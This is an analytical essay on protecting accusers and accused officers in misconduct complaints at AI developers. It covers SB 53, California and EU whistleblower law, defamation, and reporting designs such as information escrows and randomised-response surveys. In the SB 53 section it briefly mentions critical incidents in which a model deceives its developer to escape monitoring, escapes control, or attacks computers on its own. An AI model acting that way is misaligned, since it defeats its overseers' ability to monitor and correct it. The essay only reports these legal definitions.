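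The totals would be hard to interpret. A company with two complaints a year may have honest managers or frightened staff, and an increase after a new policy could mean that staff are more willing to complain. Small numbers can also reveal who was accused. If a company reported one upheld complaint against a vice-president, and one vice-president had just left, readers would assume the complaint was about that person, perhaps wrongly. Companies could reduce this risk by combining several years of figures and by reporting complaints about senior staff separately only when there are enough of them. The most useful figure for someone considering a complaint would be how often investigators uphold complaints about senior people compared with complaints about everyone else.

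**Notice and a right of reply** would be easy for companies to provide. OpenAI promises to treat the subjects of a complaint fairly and to interview "those involved", but does not say that the accused will be told the allegation, shown the main evidence or allowed to respond before managers decide on a penalty. The three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 say they never received a written account of what they had mishandled.

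The usual worry is that an executive who is warned about a complaint will destroy evidence or, as Ilya Sutskever feared Altman would, make the complaint disappear. An investigator can deal with most of this by copying the records first, which might take a day in the invented case. The investigator could then give the vice-president the date of the meeting, the statement in the minutes and the log that seems to contradict it, and allow a few days for a reply. The vice-president would not need the engineer's name to explain the log. Withholding the name is much harder to justify when the case rests on a private conversation, because the accused can't say much about a remark without knowing who claims to have heard it.

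## What the law protects, and what it owes the accused

If a company breaks its promise not to retaliate, staff may be unable to enforce that promise in court. Statutes offer firmer protection, but each covers only certain people who report certain things to certain recipients. The most specific one for AI developers is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It adds several protections for accusers but gives the person accused no right of reply.

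### Who may report what under SB 53

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It puts heavier duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Its whistleblower rules are in sections 1107 and 1107.1 of California's Labor Code.

Section 1107, as reproduced by the legal reference site FindLaw, defines a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes injury or loss of property, and loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to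 provoke it.

It is unclear how many people this definition covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, suggests that it could include everyone who works on information security, since they all help to guard the weights. Or it could cover only the few members of a safety team who handle catastrophic risks. It excludes contractors, although developers often hire them to test models.

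Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a sufficient likelihood that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

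This definition does not cover the hypothetical engineer whose vice-president misreported a cyberattack test. The test measured whether the model helps people carry out attacks, and attacks directed by a person fall outside the definition, however much damage they do. The engineer might qualify if the test had measured whether the model attacks computers on its own.

The engineer may do better by reporting a breach of SB 53 itself. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or how it manages them, although the law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent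 danger of death or serious injury.

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI developers, explains that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it fails to comply with its own framework. This partly closes a gap that Bommasani and colleagues identified before SB 53 passed, when a company could release a model in breach of its safety policy without breaking the law. If the vice-president's company had promised in its framework to finish the cyberattack test before release, the engineer could report the release as a violation.

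Fines under SB 53 apply to the company. The law sets no penalty for an officer who caused the breach, so any consequences for that person depend on the employer or another law.

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older law, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law, so staff who are not covered employees under SB 53 can still report breaches of it. Section 1102.5 applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it is for many safety researchers. It also protects employees whose employer believes they have made a report or may make one. This covers someone whose manager punishes them after wrongly guessing that they wrote an anonymous complaint. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such wording, so someone wrongly suspected of reporting a danger that involved no breach of the law may have no claim under it.

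In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) argues that SB 53's vague and narrow definitions make it "all but unusable for whistleblowers". That criticism is fair for the rule on catastrophic dangers, since few employees could show whether a new kind of risk threatens more or fewer than 50 people. It is too harsh on the rest of the law, because someone who reports a skipped test or a false public statement under section 1102.5 doesn't have to estimate deaths.

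### The anonymous process and the accused officer

Large developers must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. They must also send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. These updates benefit staff at OpenAI, whose own policy sets no deadline for answering a safety concern.

LawAI points out that an employee may use the process based on a good-faith belief, but the ban on retaliation protects only people with "reasonable cause" for theirs. Someone could therefore use the process properly, lose their anonymity and not be protected by this part of the law.

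The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. According to the text at FindLaw, this duty does not apply to an officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

The exception removes a duty to tell the accused officer but does not forbid anyone from doing so. The other officers still receive the report, and any of them could tell the accused. If a report accused Dario Amodei, for example, Anthropic would have to share it with its president, his sister Daniela. The law would not stop her from telling him, though there is no reason to assume she would. An accused officer could also notice that a colleague's quarterly file is longer than theirs and guess why.

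The rule also covers only the quarterly reports. SB 53 doesn't specify who should run the anonymous process, so the accused person, or someone who works for them, could run it. LawAI points out that the law doesn't explicitly bar companies from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, and that identifying one will often be easy if only covered employees can use the process.

SB 53 also does not require a company to tell the accused officer about the allegation, even after investigators have secured the records. A company could comply with the whole process and still dismiss the officer without hearing their side.

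### Three accusations against an officer

Suppose an officer learns that a model has deceived its developer in a way that counts as a critical safety incident, and orders staff not to report it to the state. Once the 15-day reporting deadline passes, the company is in breach of SB 53. A covered employee can rely on SB 53's own whistleblower section, and a colleague in marketing can rely on section 1102.5. Neither has to prove the breach, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe it happened. Before the deadline, their position is weaker because the company may not have broken any law yet.

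Naming the officer does not remove this protection, but the company could then accept that the employee was entitled to report the missing notice and claim that it punished them for recklessly accusing a colleague. Google did something similar when it gave Satrajit Chatterjee a written warning that cited "uncredible claims" of fraud. An employee can weaken that argument by first reporting that the company missed the deadline and then, separately, what the officer said and who heard it.

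Suppose an officer promises two executives the same job running research and lies to both about the company's plans. This is roughly what Ilya Sutskever accused Sam Altman of in 2023, and Altman maintains that he is honest. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 would normally protect a complaint about this, because lying to a colleague about strategy is usually legal. A complaint might be protected if the officer told investors the same lie, because that could breach securities law. Lying to the directors might also violate the officer's legal duties to the company, although an employee would want a lawyer's opinion before relying on that.

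Suppose an officer bullies an engineer who criticised a launch, shouting at her in meetings and giving her work to others. California has no general law against workplace bullying, so neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers a complaint about the bullying alone. But if the officer bullied her because she had reported a breach of SB 53, the bullying may itself be illegal retaliation. A colleague who reported it would then be reporting a Labor Code violation and could rely on section 1102.5. Other laws apply if the officer bullied her because of her sex or race.

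The law does not protect these complaints in proportion to their value for safety. Directors might learn more about whether to trust a chief executive from a well-documented pattern of lies to colleagues than from one incident report filed late, but the law protects the person who discloses the late filing.

### Complaining to someone who already knows

For some years it was unclear whether California protected an employee who complained directly to the wrongdoer. A person accused by name often already knows what they did, so telling them might not count as disclosing it.

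The state's Supreme Court settled this in a case about a nightclub bartender who had complained to the owner that he had not paid her for three shifts. He fired her, threatened to report her to the immigration authorities and told her never to come back. A lower court held that section 1102.5 did not protect her complaint, because the owner must already have known about the unpaid wages.

All seven justices disagreed. Justice Liu (2023), in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.*, reasoned that "disclose" can mean to bring something into the open, even if the recipient already knows it. Home sellers in California, for instance, have to disclose that a house has a patio. He also pointed out that lawmakers had protected reports to anyone with authority to "correct" a violation, and that a wrongdoer is often well placed to do that.

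The ruling also protects employees who report a violation after a colleague has already reported it. Under the lower court's approach, they might have lost protection if they knew about the earlier complaint. That would have been especially damaging for complaints about powerful people, which investigators can seldom uphold on one person's word. The ruling also helps Devin Kim's claim against xAI, because some of the warnings he describes went to his supervisor, Jimmy Ba, who by Kim's account knew about the problems.

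A report made to the accused is protected only if the accused is a suitable recipient. A manager qualifies because they have authority over the employee. A teammate with no power to investigate or correct the problem probably doesn't, so someone who confronts a teammate privately would be wise to tell a manager in writing as well.

Liu answered the objection that this would turn everyday disputes into whistleblower cases by saying that the law excludes disagreements over "discretionary decisions, policy choices, interpersonal dynamics" and other matters that break no law. Much of what executives at AI companies accuse one another of would be excluded. But the statute protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that a rival broke the law, whatever their motive for reporting it.

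### When an employer retaliates, and when it dismisses the accused

The burdens of proof under SB 53 are the same as in Kim's case. A covered employee can also ask for a court order that could restore their job before trial. The judge needs only "reasonable cause" to believe that a violation happened and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other staff into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. However, the company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct, so it may get around the order if it can point to a plausible breach, such as a copied file.

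Financial penalties are a weaker deterrent. LawAI notes that the state's fine for retaliating is at most $10,000, which means little to a company with revenue above $500 million. A private lawsuit could cost far more, although Luskin complains that SB 53 does not spell out back pay or damages, so lawyers will have to argue about them. The law does allow an employee who wins to recover legal fees.

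California law protects the accused less than it protects the whistleblower. Most private employees work "at will", so a company can dismiss them without holding a hearing or proving anything. The main exception is for people whose employer has promised to dismiss them only for good cause, as in some executives' contracts.

California's Supreme Court explained what such a promise requires in *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall International* (1998). Two women at an insurance broker had accused Ralph Cotran, a senior executive, of sexual harassment, which he denied. The company investigated and dismissed him, and he sued. The trial judge asked the jury to decide whether Cotran had harassed the women. The Supreme Court held that the jury should instead have decided whether the company honestly reached a reasonable conclusion, based on substantial evidence, after a proper investigation. As part of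 that investigation, the employer must tell the accused what the claim is and give him a chance to respond.

That is a sensible standard for a named complaint at an AI company, since an employer cannot run a criminal trial for every dispute between colleagues. An employer can meet it even if a careful investigation reaches the wrong answer. But it would probably not help the head of evaluations in the invented case, who is likely to be employed at will, unless the company had promised better terms.

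### The European Union

European law covers the accused in much more detail. The EU Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires member states to pass laws protecting people who report breaches of EU law they learned of through work. These laws vary between countries, but the minimum requirements are the same.

Under the Directive, the accused, or "person concerned", has the right to be presumed innocent, to have a fair trial, to be heard and to see their file. Authorities must keep the person's identity confidential while they investigate, and company reporting channels must protect the identities of everyone a report mentions. A company that told all its staff the name of an accused manager on the first day of an inquiry would struggle to show that it had complied.

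The accuser's identity is also confidential, which can conflict with the accused's right to a defence. Investigators may reveal who made a report if the law requires it and doing so is necessary and proportionate, for example to protect that right. They must normally warn the accuser first and explain why in writing. An accusation about a private conversation is more likely to justify disclosure than one based on a test log.

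To qualify for protection, an accuser needs to have had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it. As in California, motive is irrelevant. Member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information and provide for compensation for the damage they cause. An accuser who was careless and lacked reasonable grounds loses the Directive's protection, but the Directive does not require member states to punish them.

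The Directive protects public accusations only under certain conditions. The accuser can go public after reporting to the authorities, with or without an internal report first, if nobody took appropriate action in time, usually within three months. They can also go public at once if they reasonably believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or have little prospect of working, perhaps because someone might destroy the evidence or an official is colluding with the wrongdoer. An engineer who goes public only because her company hasn't answered her report within a week meets none of these conditions.

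An accuser who meets these conditions is generally not liable for defamation, provided they reasonably believed that what they disclosed was necessary to reveal the breach. For example, they might need to name the head of evaluations to explain how a false result reached a regulator, but they would not need to add that he is having an affair.

Since 2 August 2026 the Directive has explicitly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, and as far as is known, later amendments to the Act have not changed this. Koivula and Koch explain that the Directive protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees, which makes it much wider than SB 53. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, so the Directive could protect an employee who accuses an officer of hiding an incident. Lying to a fellow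 executive about strategy breaches neither the AI Act nor SB 53.

AIWI says the protection from retaliation applies to people whose contracts are governed by EU law. This is the biggest limit for staff at American developers. An engineer in San Francisco on a Californian contract can still send information to the European AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, but would have to rely mainly on the Office's confidentiality. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days, say within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

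OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Kodama and Chen quote its promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks from a company's models. Retaliation here includes poor performance reviews and legal action as well as dismissal. The promise refers to "publishing or providing information" to competent authorities, and it is unclear whether "publishing" would cover a post on social media. The promise is also about risks from models, so a complaint that an executive is dishonest would have to be connected to such a risk.

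### Naming a colleague in public

Whistleblower laws mostly restrain employers, but a colleague named on social media or in a newspaper can sue the accuser personally for defamation. In the United States, the colleague generally has to show that the accuser made a false statement of fact about them to other people, that it harmed their reputation, and that the accuser was at fault.

The law protects opinions that do not imply false facts. An engineer can call the head of evaluations reckless, or a poor leader, and a court will usually treat this as opinion. "He told the committee that the model had passed when he knew it had failed" is a statement of fact, because evidence could prove it wrong. Adding "in my opinion" does not change that, as the US Supreme Court made clear in 1990. An accuser is much safer if they set out what they know and let readers draw the conclusion, because readers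 can then see that "reckless" is a judgement about those facts.

A true statement cannot be defamatory, and small errors don't matter if the substance is right. When the subject is of public concern, as AI safety normally is, the accused usually has to prove that the statement was false. But a person who repeats a rumour is as responsible for it as if they had made it up, even if they add "I heard that". This is a serious risk for accusers who rely on secondhand evidence. Sutskever's claim that Stripe had "essentially fired" Greg Brockman came from Mira Murati, and he had not checked it. He told only three directors, but if he had posted it online, he would have been answerable for whether it was true.

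How careful an accuser must be depends on who the accused is. A public figure must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the accuser knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. Failing to check is not enough by itself, although deliberately avoiding the truth can be. Altman and Elon Musk are plainly public figures. When Helen Toner accused Altman on a podcast of lying to the board, this rule gave her considerable protection for honest mistakes.

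A private person suing for defamation usually needs to show only that the accuser was careless. Most managers and researchers at AI companies are probably private people, even if they are well known in their field. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that a scientist did not become a public figure merely because a senator had publicly mocked his research grants. Likewise, an accuser can't turn a colleague into a public figure by accusing them and then rely on the stricter standard that public figures must meet. Naming a team leader is therefore legally riskier than naming a chief executive, although the chief executive can spend more on a lawsuit.

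Some statements are "privileged", meaning the accused cannot successfully sue over them even if they are false. In California this covers what people write in court filings and say in testimony. Todor Markov could therefore declare in Musk's lawsuit, with little fear of a defamation suit, that Altman had "directly lied to employees", a claim Altman has contradicted. Repeating such statements outside court, such as at a party or on a podcast, can create a new risk. News organisations have their own protection for fair and accurate reports of court cases.

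Reports that ask a government agency to act are also privileged in California. Since 2021, the privilege has not covered false reports of a crime to law enforcement by people who know the report is false or recklessly disregard the truth.

A complaint to human resources has a weaker, conditional privilege, which exists because the employee and the company share an interest in the subject. The accuser loses it by acting with malice, which means ill will towards the accused or lacking reasonable grounds for the claim. Disliking the accused can therefore matter here, though it doesn't in whistleblower law. The privilege is also more likely to cover a message to an investigator than a post in a Slack channel that thousands of colleagues can read, most of whom have no need to know.

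California law makes weak defamation suits expensive for the people who bring them. Someone sued for speaking on a public issue can ask the judge to dismiss the case early, before the costly exchange of evidence. The person suing must then produce enough evidence to show that they could win, and must usually pay the speaker's legal fees if they can't. A person who wants to sue over an accusation normally has only a year from its publication to do so.

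In England, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the accuser is in a worse position. The accused must show serious harm to their reputation, but the accuser must then prove that the statement was true or establish another defence, such as a reasonable belief that publishing it was in the public interest. English law has no special rule for public figures.

### Congress and New York

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. The main proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in May 2025 with five other senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology, a breach of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The bill sets no minimum number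 of deaths that a danger must threaten to qualify, and unlike SB 53, it would stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration.

Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November. If Congress does not pass it before the new session begins on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what shape their work on AI would take.

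The bill would have helped the engineer in the cyberattack case, who could have reported the danger regardless of whether a person or the model directed the attack. It would have done little for a complaint that an officer lies to or bullies colleagues, unless the conduct was connected to one of the listed dangers or violations.

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) want lawmakers to go further than the current proposals. They cite OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed ChatGPT's "adult mode", and argue that almost nobody could prove that this was retaliation. OpenAI denies retaliating and says it dismissed her for discrimination, which she denies. The subject of her complaint matters because an objection to sexual content in a chatbot is not a report of a catastrophic risk under SB 53. She would therefore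 first have to show that she reasonably believed the product would break some law. A wider statute could remove that obstacle, but a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI's stated reason was a pretext.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but requires more detailed safety frameworks. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days, so an officer in New York who hides an incident will put the company in breach sooner.

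New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, already goes further than California's. LawAI notes that it covers contractors and significant dangers that threaten even one person. An engineer who tells a supervisor that a model helps people attack hospitals could be protected without showing that anyone broke a law. Before taking the same report to a public body, she would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer, with exceptions that include when she reasonably fears that a supervisor would destroy the evidence.

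## Reporting systems that protect accusers and test their claims

A law against retaliation mostly helps employees after a manager has punished them, and they may then spend years proving why the manager did it. Researchers have also looked for ways to make retaliation harder. A reporting escrow holds a complaint unopened until a set condition is met, usually a second complaint about the same person. A garbled survey randomly records some "no" answers as "yes", so a recorded "yes" doesn't prove that the person answered "yes". Both designs grew out of work on harassment and corruption, where accusers also face a powerful person who may be able to guess who complained.

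### The reporting escrow

Being the second person to accuse a powerful colleague is usually safer than being the first. The first accuser has only their own word against the colleague's and can't know whether anyone else will come forward. If several people each wait for someone else, nobody complains, even though they would all have been willing to complain together. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, compare these people to hungry penguins on an ice floe, none of which wants to dive in first in case a killer whale is waiting.

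Under one proposal, a victim of harassment could leave a written complaint with an intermediary outside the employer or university. The intermediary would keep it confidential until someone else named the same person, then send both complaints to the investigators together, so that neither accuser had to come forward alone. Accusers would not know when writing whether they were the first to complain about that person.

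This also makes the complaints better evidence, because the second accuser cannot have copied a complaint they did not know about. Suppose two engineers separately write that a manager told them to delete a failed safety test and call it a "configuration error". If they have not talked to each other, it is hard to explain why both would report that phrase unless the manager used it.

An escrow can also help people who are unsure whether they have anything to complain about. Ayres and Unkovic give the example of a student who wonders whether a professor's lingering hug crossed a line, and who would feel surer after learning that other students had objected too. An engineer whose manager once asked them to leave out a result "for now" is in a similar position, because one such request might be a sensible response to a faulty test, while five would be a habit.

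Ayres and Unkovic simulated harassment at a university to estimate the benefit of an escrow. They assumed that 10 per cent of victims would complain without encouragement, and that an escrow would attract 15 per cent of those who would otherwise stay silent. In the simulation, the escrow raised the chance that a harassing professor would be investigated from 27.3 to 31.2 per cent.

That gain is modest and depends on guessed values, which they chose after informally asking professors and students. They also assumed that more than nine in ten harassers had at least two victims, which favours a system that needs two complaints. When they assumed instead that 70 per cent of victims would complain directly, the escrow slightly reduced the number of investigations, because some people who would have spoken up left their complaints with the intermediary. An escrow is therefore most useful where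 people are already afraid to complain.

### When no second complaint arrives

In the main simulation, nearly 75 per cent of the complaints in escrow went unmatched. Requiring three complaints instead of two raised that share to 97.1 per cent and made investigations less likely. Professors with only one victim were slightly safer with an escrow than without one.

Ayres and Unkovic would let an accuser turn a waiting complaint into an ordinary one at any time. The intermediary could also warn accusers when a legal deadline is approaching. Even if no matching complaint arrives, the accuser has a dated account written when the events were fresh, which is better evidence than a memory several years old.

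The accused has no such record. A manager might first hear about an accusation years after the conversation it describes, when the messages that would have explained it are gone. Ayres and Unkovic suggest letting people who fear a complaint deposit their own account in advance. This could help a manager who remembers an awkward meeting, but a manager whose accuser invented the whole thing would have no reason to write an account.

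Investigators may also start to expect two complaints and take a lone accuser less seriously, which would let people get away with one offence.

Delay is a bigger problem for safety complaints than for most others. If an engineer puts an allegation that a manager hid a test result into escrow, the company may release the model while the complaint waits. The engineer could avoid this by reporting the missing result immediately as a safety concern and leaving only the claim about the manager's honesty in escrow. But the safety report may still reveal who the engineer is.

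### Callisto

The best-known escrow is Callisto, a non-profit service for survivors of sexual assault. Campus Technology's *U San Francisco Adopts Online Sexual Assault Reporting Program* (2015) described plans to start testing it that August. The New York Health Foundation, which funded the project, explains that students could keep a private, dated record, report to their university immediately, or notify the university only if another student named the same person.

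The case for waiting depends on people reoffending. Campus Technology cited estimates that repeat assailants commit nine in ten campus assaults. No comparable figure exists for managers who hide safety results, and some may do it only once, under pressure from a deadline.

Callisto later changed what happened after two users named the same person. *Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) described a version that encrypts each entry. Only a lawyer vetted by the organisation can read an entry, and only once another user has named the same person. The lawyer contacts the two users separately, and Rajan explains that the lawyer can then connect them. Callisto now says that its system is not a reporting service and shares nothing with the university.

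Ayres and Unkovic considered introducing accusers to each other and letting them decide what to do, but preferred to send matched complaints straight to investigators. They worried that people would file false complaints just to learn who else had complained. Callisto's approach gives survivors more control, which matters a great deal after an assault. However, once two accusers have talked, an investigator can no longer treat their later statements as independent evidence. Keeping a sealed copy of what each wrote before the match would solve much of this problem.

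Callisto can also match people at different universities. The Seahawk's *New encrypted technology is allowing sexual assault survivors to anonymously report perpetrators* reports that 15 per cent of Callisto's matches have been across campuses. AI researchers often move between companies, so an escrow shared by several developers might connect complaints about the same manager that no single employer would see together.

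### The garbled survey

An escrow protects accusers by letting them come forward together. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel studied how to protect an informant who may be the only one to report.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, model a manager who threatens to punish an employee if the company ever intervenes. If the company intervenes only after a complaint, the manager can infer from any intervention that the employee complained. The manager loses little by making the threat, because as long as it keeps the employee silent, it never has to be carried out. A company that responds too eagerly to every report may therefore receive fewer reports. They conclude that the company must make the link between complaints and action less clear. If it sometimes intervenes when nobody has complained, the manager can no longer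 tell whom to punish.

A survey can create the same uncertainty. Employees answer a question such as "Has your manager asked you to hide a safety result?" The software always records "yes" as "yes", but changes a random share of "no" answers to "yes". If the records leak, anyone recorded as saying "yes" can plausibly claim to have said "no".

The company can still work out how many people meant "yes". Call the share of "no" answers that the software changes *g*. The recorded "yes" answers consist of everyone who meant "yes", plus a share *g* of everyone else. Rearranging that gives:

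true rate = (recorded rate − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

Suppose *g* is 0.2 and the software records 36 "yes" answers from 100 people. The true rate is (0.36 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 20 per cent. Twenty people meant "yes", and the software changed 16 of the other 80 answers to "yes". The probability that a recorded "yes" is genuine is therefore 20/36, or about 56 per cent.

"True rate" here means the share of people who chose to answer "yes". It will be too low if some victims are still afraid to say yes, and too high if some people say yes falsely.

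The protection is greatest when complaints are rare. If only 2 per cent of people mean "yes", the same software will record "yes" for about 21.6 per cent, and fewer than one in ten of those "yes" answers will be genuine. A manager who punished everyone recorded as complaining would mostly punish people who had not complained.

In an older method, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, the person answering does the randomising. They might secretly roll a die, say "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise tell the truth. But a frightened person can ignore the die and say "no". If everyone does that, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. Having software change the answers avoids this problem, but staff have to trust that it really changes them.

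### The experiment in Bangladesh

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of survey at two factories of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. The company's senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated workers. Interviewers from a local university phoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their direct supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

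The researchers randomly assigned workers to different versions of the survey. Some workers answered directly, while others were told that the system would record some "no" answers as "yes", at a rate the researchers set at 20 per cent. The researchers also tested whether it helped if interviewers first chatted about family and hobbies, or didn't ask which team a worker belonged to.

| Type of harassment | "Yes" when asked directly | Added by garbling | Relative increase |
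|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points | 271% |

These figures already correct for the answers the system changed. Neither the friendly conversation nor leaving out the team had a statistically reliable effect overall.

This is good evidence that a lot of harassment had gone unreported because of fear, although the experiment does not fully show why garbling worked. Interviewers also told workers in the garbled groups that the system made it "safe to report an issue", which may have helped. To check, Boudreau and colleagues asked everyone another sensitive question directly, without garbling: whether supervisors obstructed requests for leave. Workers who had heard the reassurance were no more likely to say "yes", which suggests that the garbling itself made workers more willing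 to report harassment.

Some workers might also have used the protection to falsely accuse a supervisor whose job they wanted. Garbling increased reports of threats much more among men, who are more likely to become supervisors. But the effect was not consistently larger among workers with at least eight years of schooling, the factories' informal requirement for promotion. This makes it less likely that many workers lied to get promoted, but it provides little evidence about workplaces where people expect a complaint to lead to someone losing their job.

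Boudreau and colleagues used the garbled answers to estimate how often victims shared a team. About 40 per cent of teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, but only 8 per cent of those teams had a second. For threats, 17 per cent of affected teams had a second victim. They conclude that a rule requiring several accusers would miss most cases, and that escrows are unlikely to help when victims are this isolated.

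This conclusion may be too pessimistic about escrows, because the calculation used about seven workers per team and the average team had 53. If 7.7 per cent of the whole team would report sexual harassment, as in the garbled survey, an average team would have about four such people. Some might have been harassed by different supervisors, since teams usually had two, and answering a phone survey takes less courage than signing a complaint. Still, an escrow open to the whole team would have found more matches than the survey could.

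### What a second report adds

A second complaint is much stronger evidence if the person making it did not rely on the first. Suppose directors initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that a manager hid a failed test, or odds of 1 to 9. An engineer then reports that the manager did. If such a report is ten times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 10 to 9, a probability of about 53 per cent.

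If another engineer discovered the same thing independently, her report multiplies the odds by ten again, which brings them to 100 to 9, a probability of about 92 per cent.

But perhaps she only heard about it from her colleague and believed him. If so, she would have said the same thing whether or not the manager had hidden the test, so her report leaves the probability at 53 per cent. Twenty more people repeating the story would not change it either. For the same reason, directors could not count Ilya Sutskever's memo as a second source for episodes he had learned about from Mira Murati.

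Many real cases fall in between. The second engineer might have seen an odd gap in the test log but suspected the manager only after talking to her colleague. If her report is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the probability that the claim is true rises to about 69 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but it helps investigators to ask how likely the second report would have been if the claim were false.

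Accusers can also influence one another without speaking. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models accusers who want to report only if others will. They decide partly based on what they expect others to do, so their reports are less informative about what the accused did. The problem arises when the punishment is large compared with what the offender gains, and one proposed remedy is a smaller punishment. A company that uses its complaints system only for dismissals may therefore learn less from it than one that also uses it to order an audit or take a manager off a particular decision.

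### How a faction could use an escrow

Any two people working together can trigger an escrow that opens after two complaints. If two allies of one vice-president want to get rid of another, each can deposit an account of the same meeting, and investigators will receive what looks like independent confirmation. Ayres and Unkovic acknowledge that collusion may be harder to detect in an escrow than among people who complain openly.

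A friend of the accused manager could also abuse the system by filing a false complaint about the manager, which might trigger a match and reveal who else had complained. To discourage this, Ayres and Unkovic would prevent accusers from withdrawing a complaint for one or two years. The intermediary would also verify accusers' identities and could refuse to forward a complaint that seemed empty or made in bad faith. An AI developer would also be wise not to introduce matched accusers until an investigator has interviewed both.

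Investigators should interview two accusers separately, before either learns who the other is. People who have rehearsed a story together will probably agree about its main events but may struggle with unexpected questions, such as who left the meeting first or what was on the screen. Investigators shouldn't demand perfect agreement, because honest witnesses also remember details differently. Identical wording in supposedly separate accounts is often more suspicious than a disagreement about the time.

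The complaint form should ask for firsthand evidence and have accusers separate what they saw from what someone told them. Investigators can then trace each claim to its original source and count that source only once. If two accusers rely on the same colleague, investigators should interview that colleague next.

Accusers should also disclose any **links between them**, including whether they have discussed the complaint, whether anyone encouraged them to make it, and whether any of them stands to get the accused person's job. A link does not make a complaint false, and it is less worrying than an attempt to hide it. People often confide in a colleague after something upsetting, and that colleague can be a useful witness to what they said at the time. The accused may know about links that the accusers left out, which is another reason to let the accused respond before anyone decides.

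Even without collusion, managers with more staff are more likely to receive two unfounded complaints. If each employee has a 1 per cent chance of making an unfounded complaint about their manager, a manager of five people has about a 0.1 per cent chance of receiving two or more. For an executive responsible for 200 people, the chance is about 60 per cent. Reaching the threshold should therefore start an inquiry but never count as a finding.

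### Using these designs at an AI developer

Garbled surveys are hard to use in small teams. If none of a manager's eight staff has a complaint, the software will still record three or more "yes" answers about 20 per cent of the time when *g* is 0.2. With 100 people, random garbling alone would typically move the estimated rate by four or five percentage points.

Boudreau and colleagues reduced this noise by deciding in advance that the system would record two answers in every ten as "yes", whatever the workers said. In the example with 100 people and a true rate of 20 per cent, this would cut the typical error from garbling to about two percentage points. But it weakens the protection, because if the software presets exactly one answer in a team of five, two recorded "yes" answers prove that somebody really complained.

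Repeating a survey creates a similar problem. Someone with no complaint has less than a 1 per cent chance of being randomly recorded as "yes" three times in a row. A company that links each person's answers over time could therefore identify those who keep complaining. It should either remove those links or have an outside organisation hold the records.

Rare acts are a bigger obstacle for escrows. If a vice-president lies to a safety committee once and one engineer knows, that engineer's complaint may never be matched. An escrow works better if it also accepts complaints from witnesses, such as a committee member who noticed that the numbers looked wrong. It needs a rule about what counts as a match. A complaint that the vice-president shouts at people is worth investigating, but it does little to support a claim about a falsified test.

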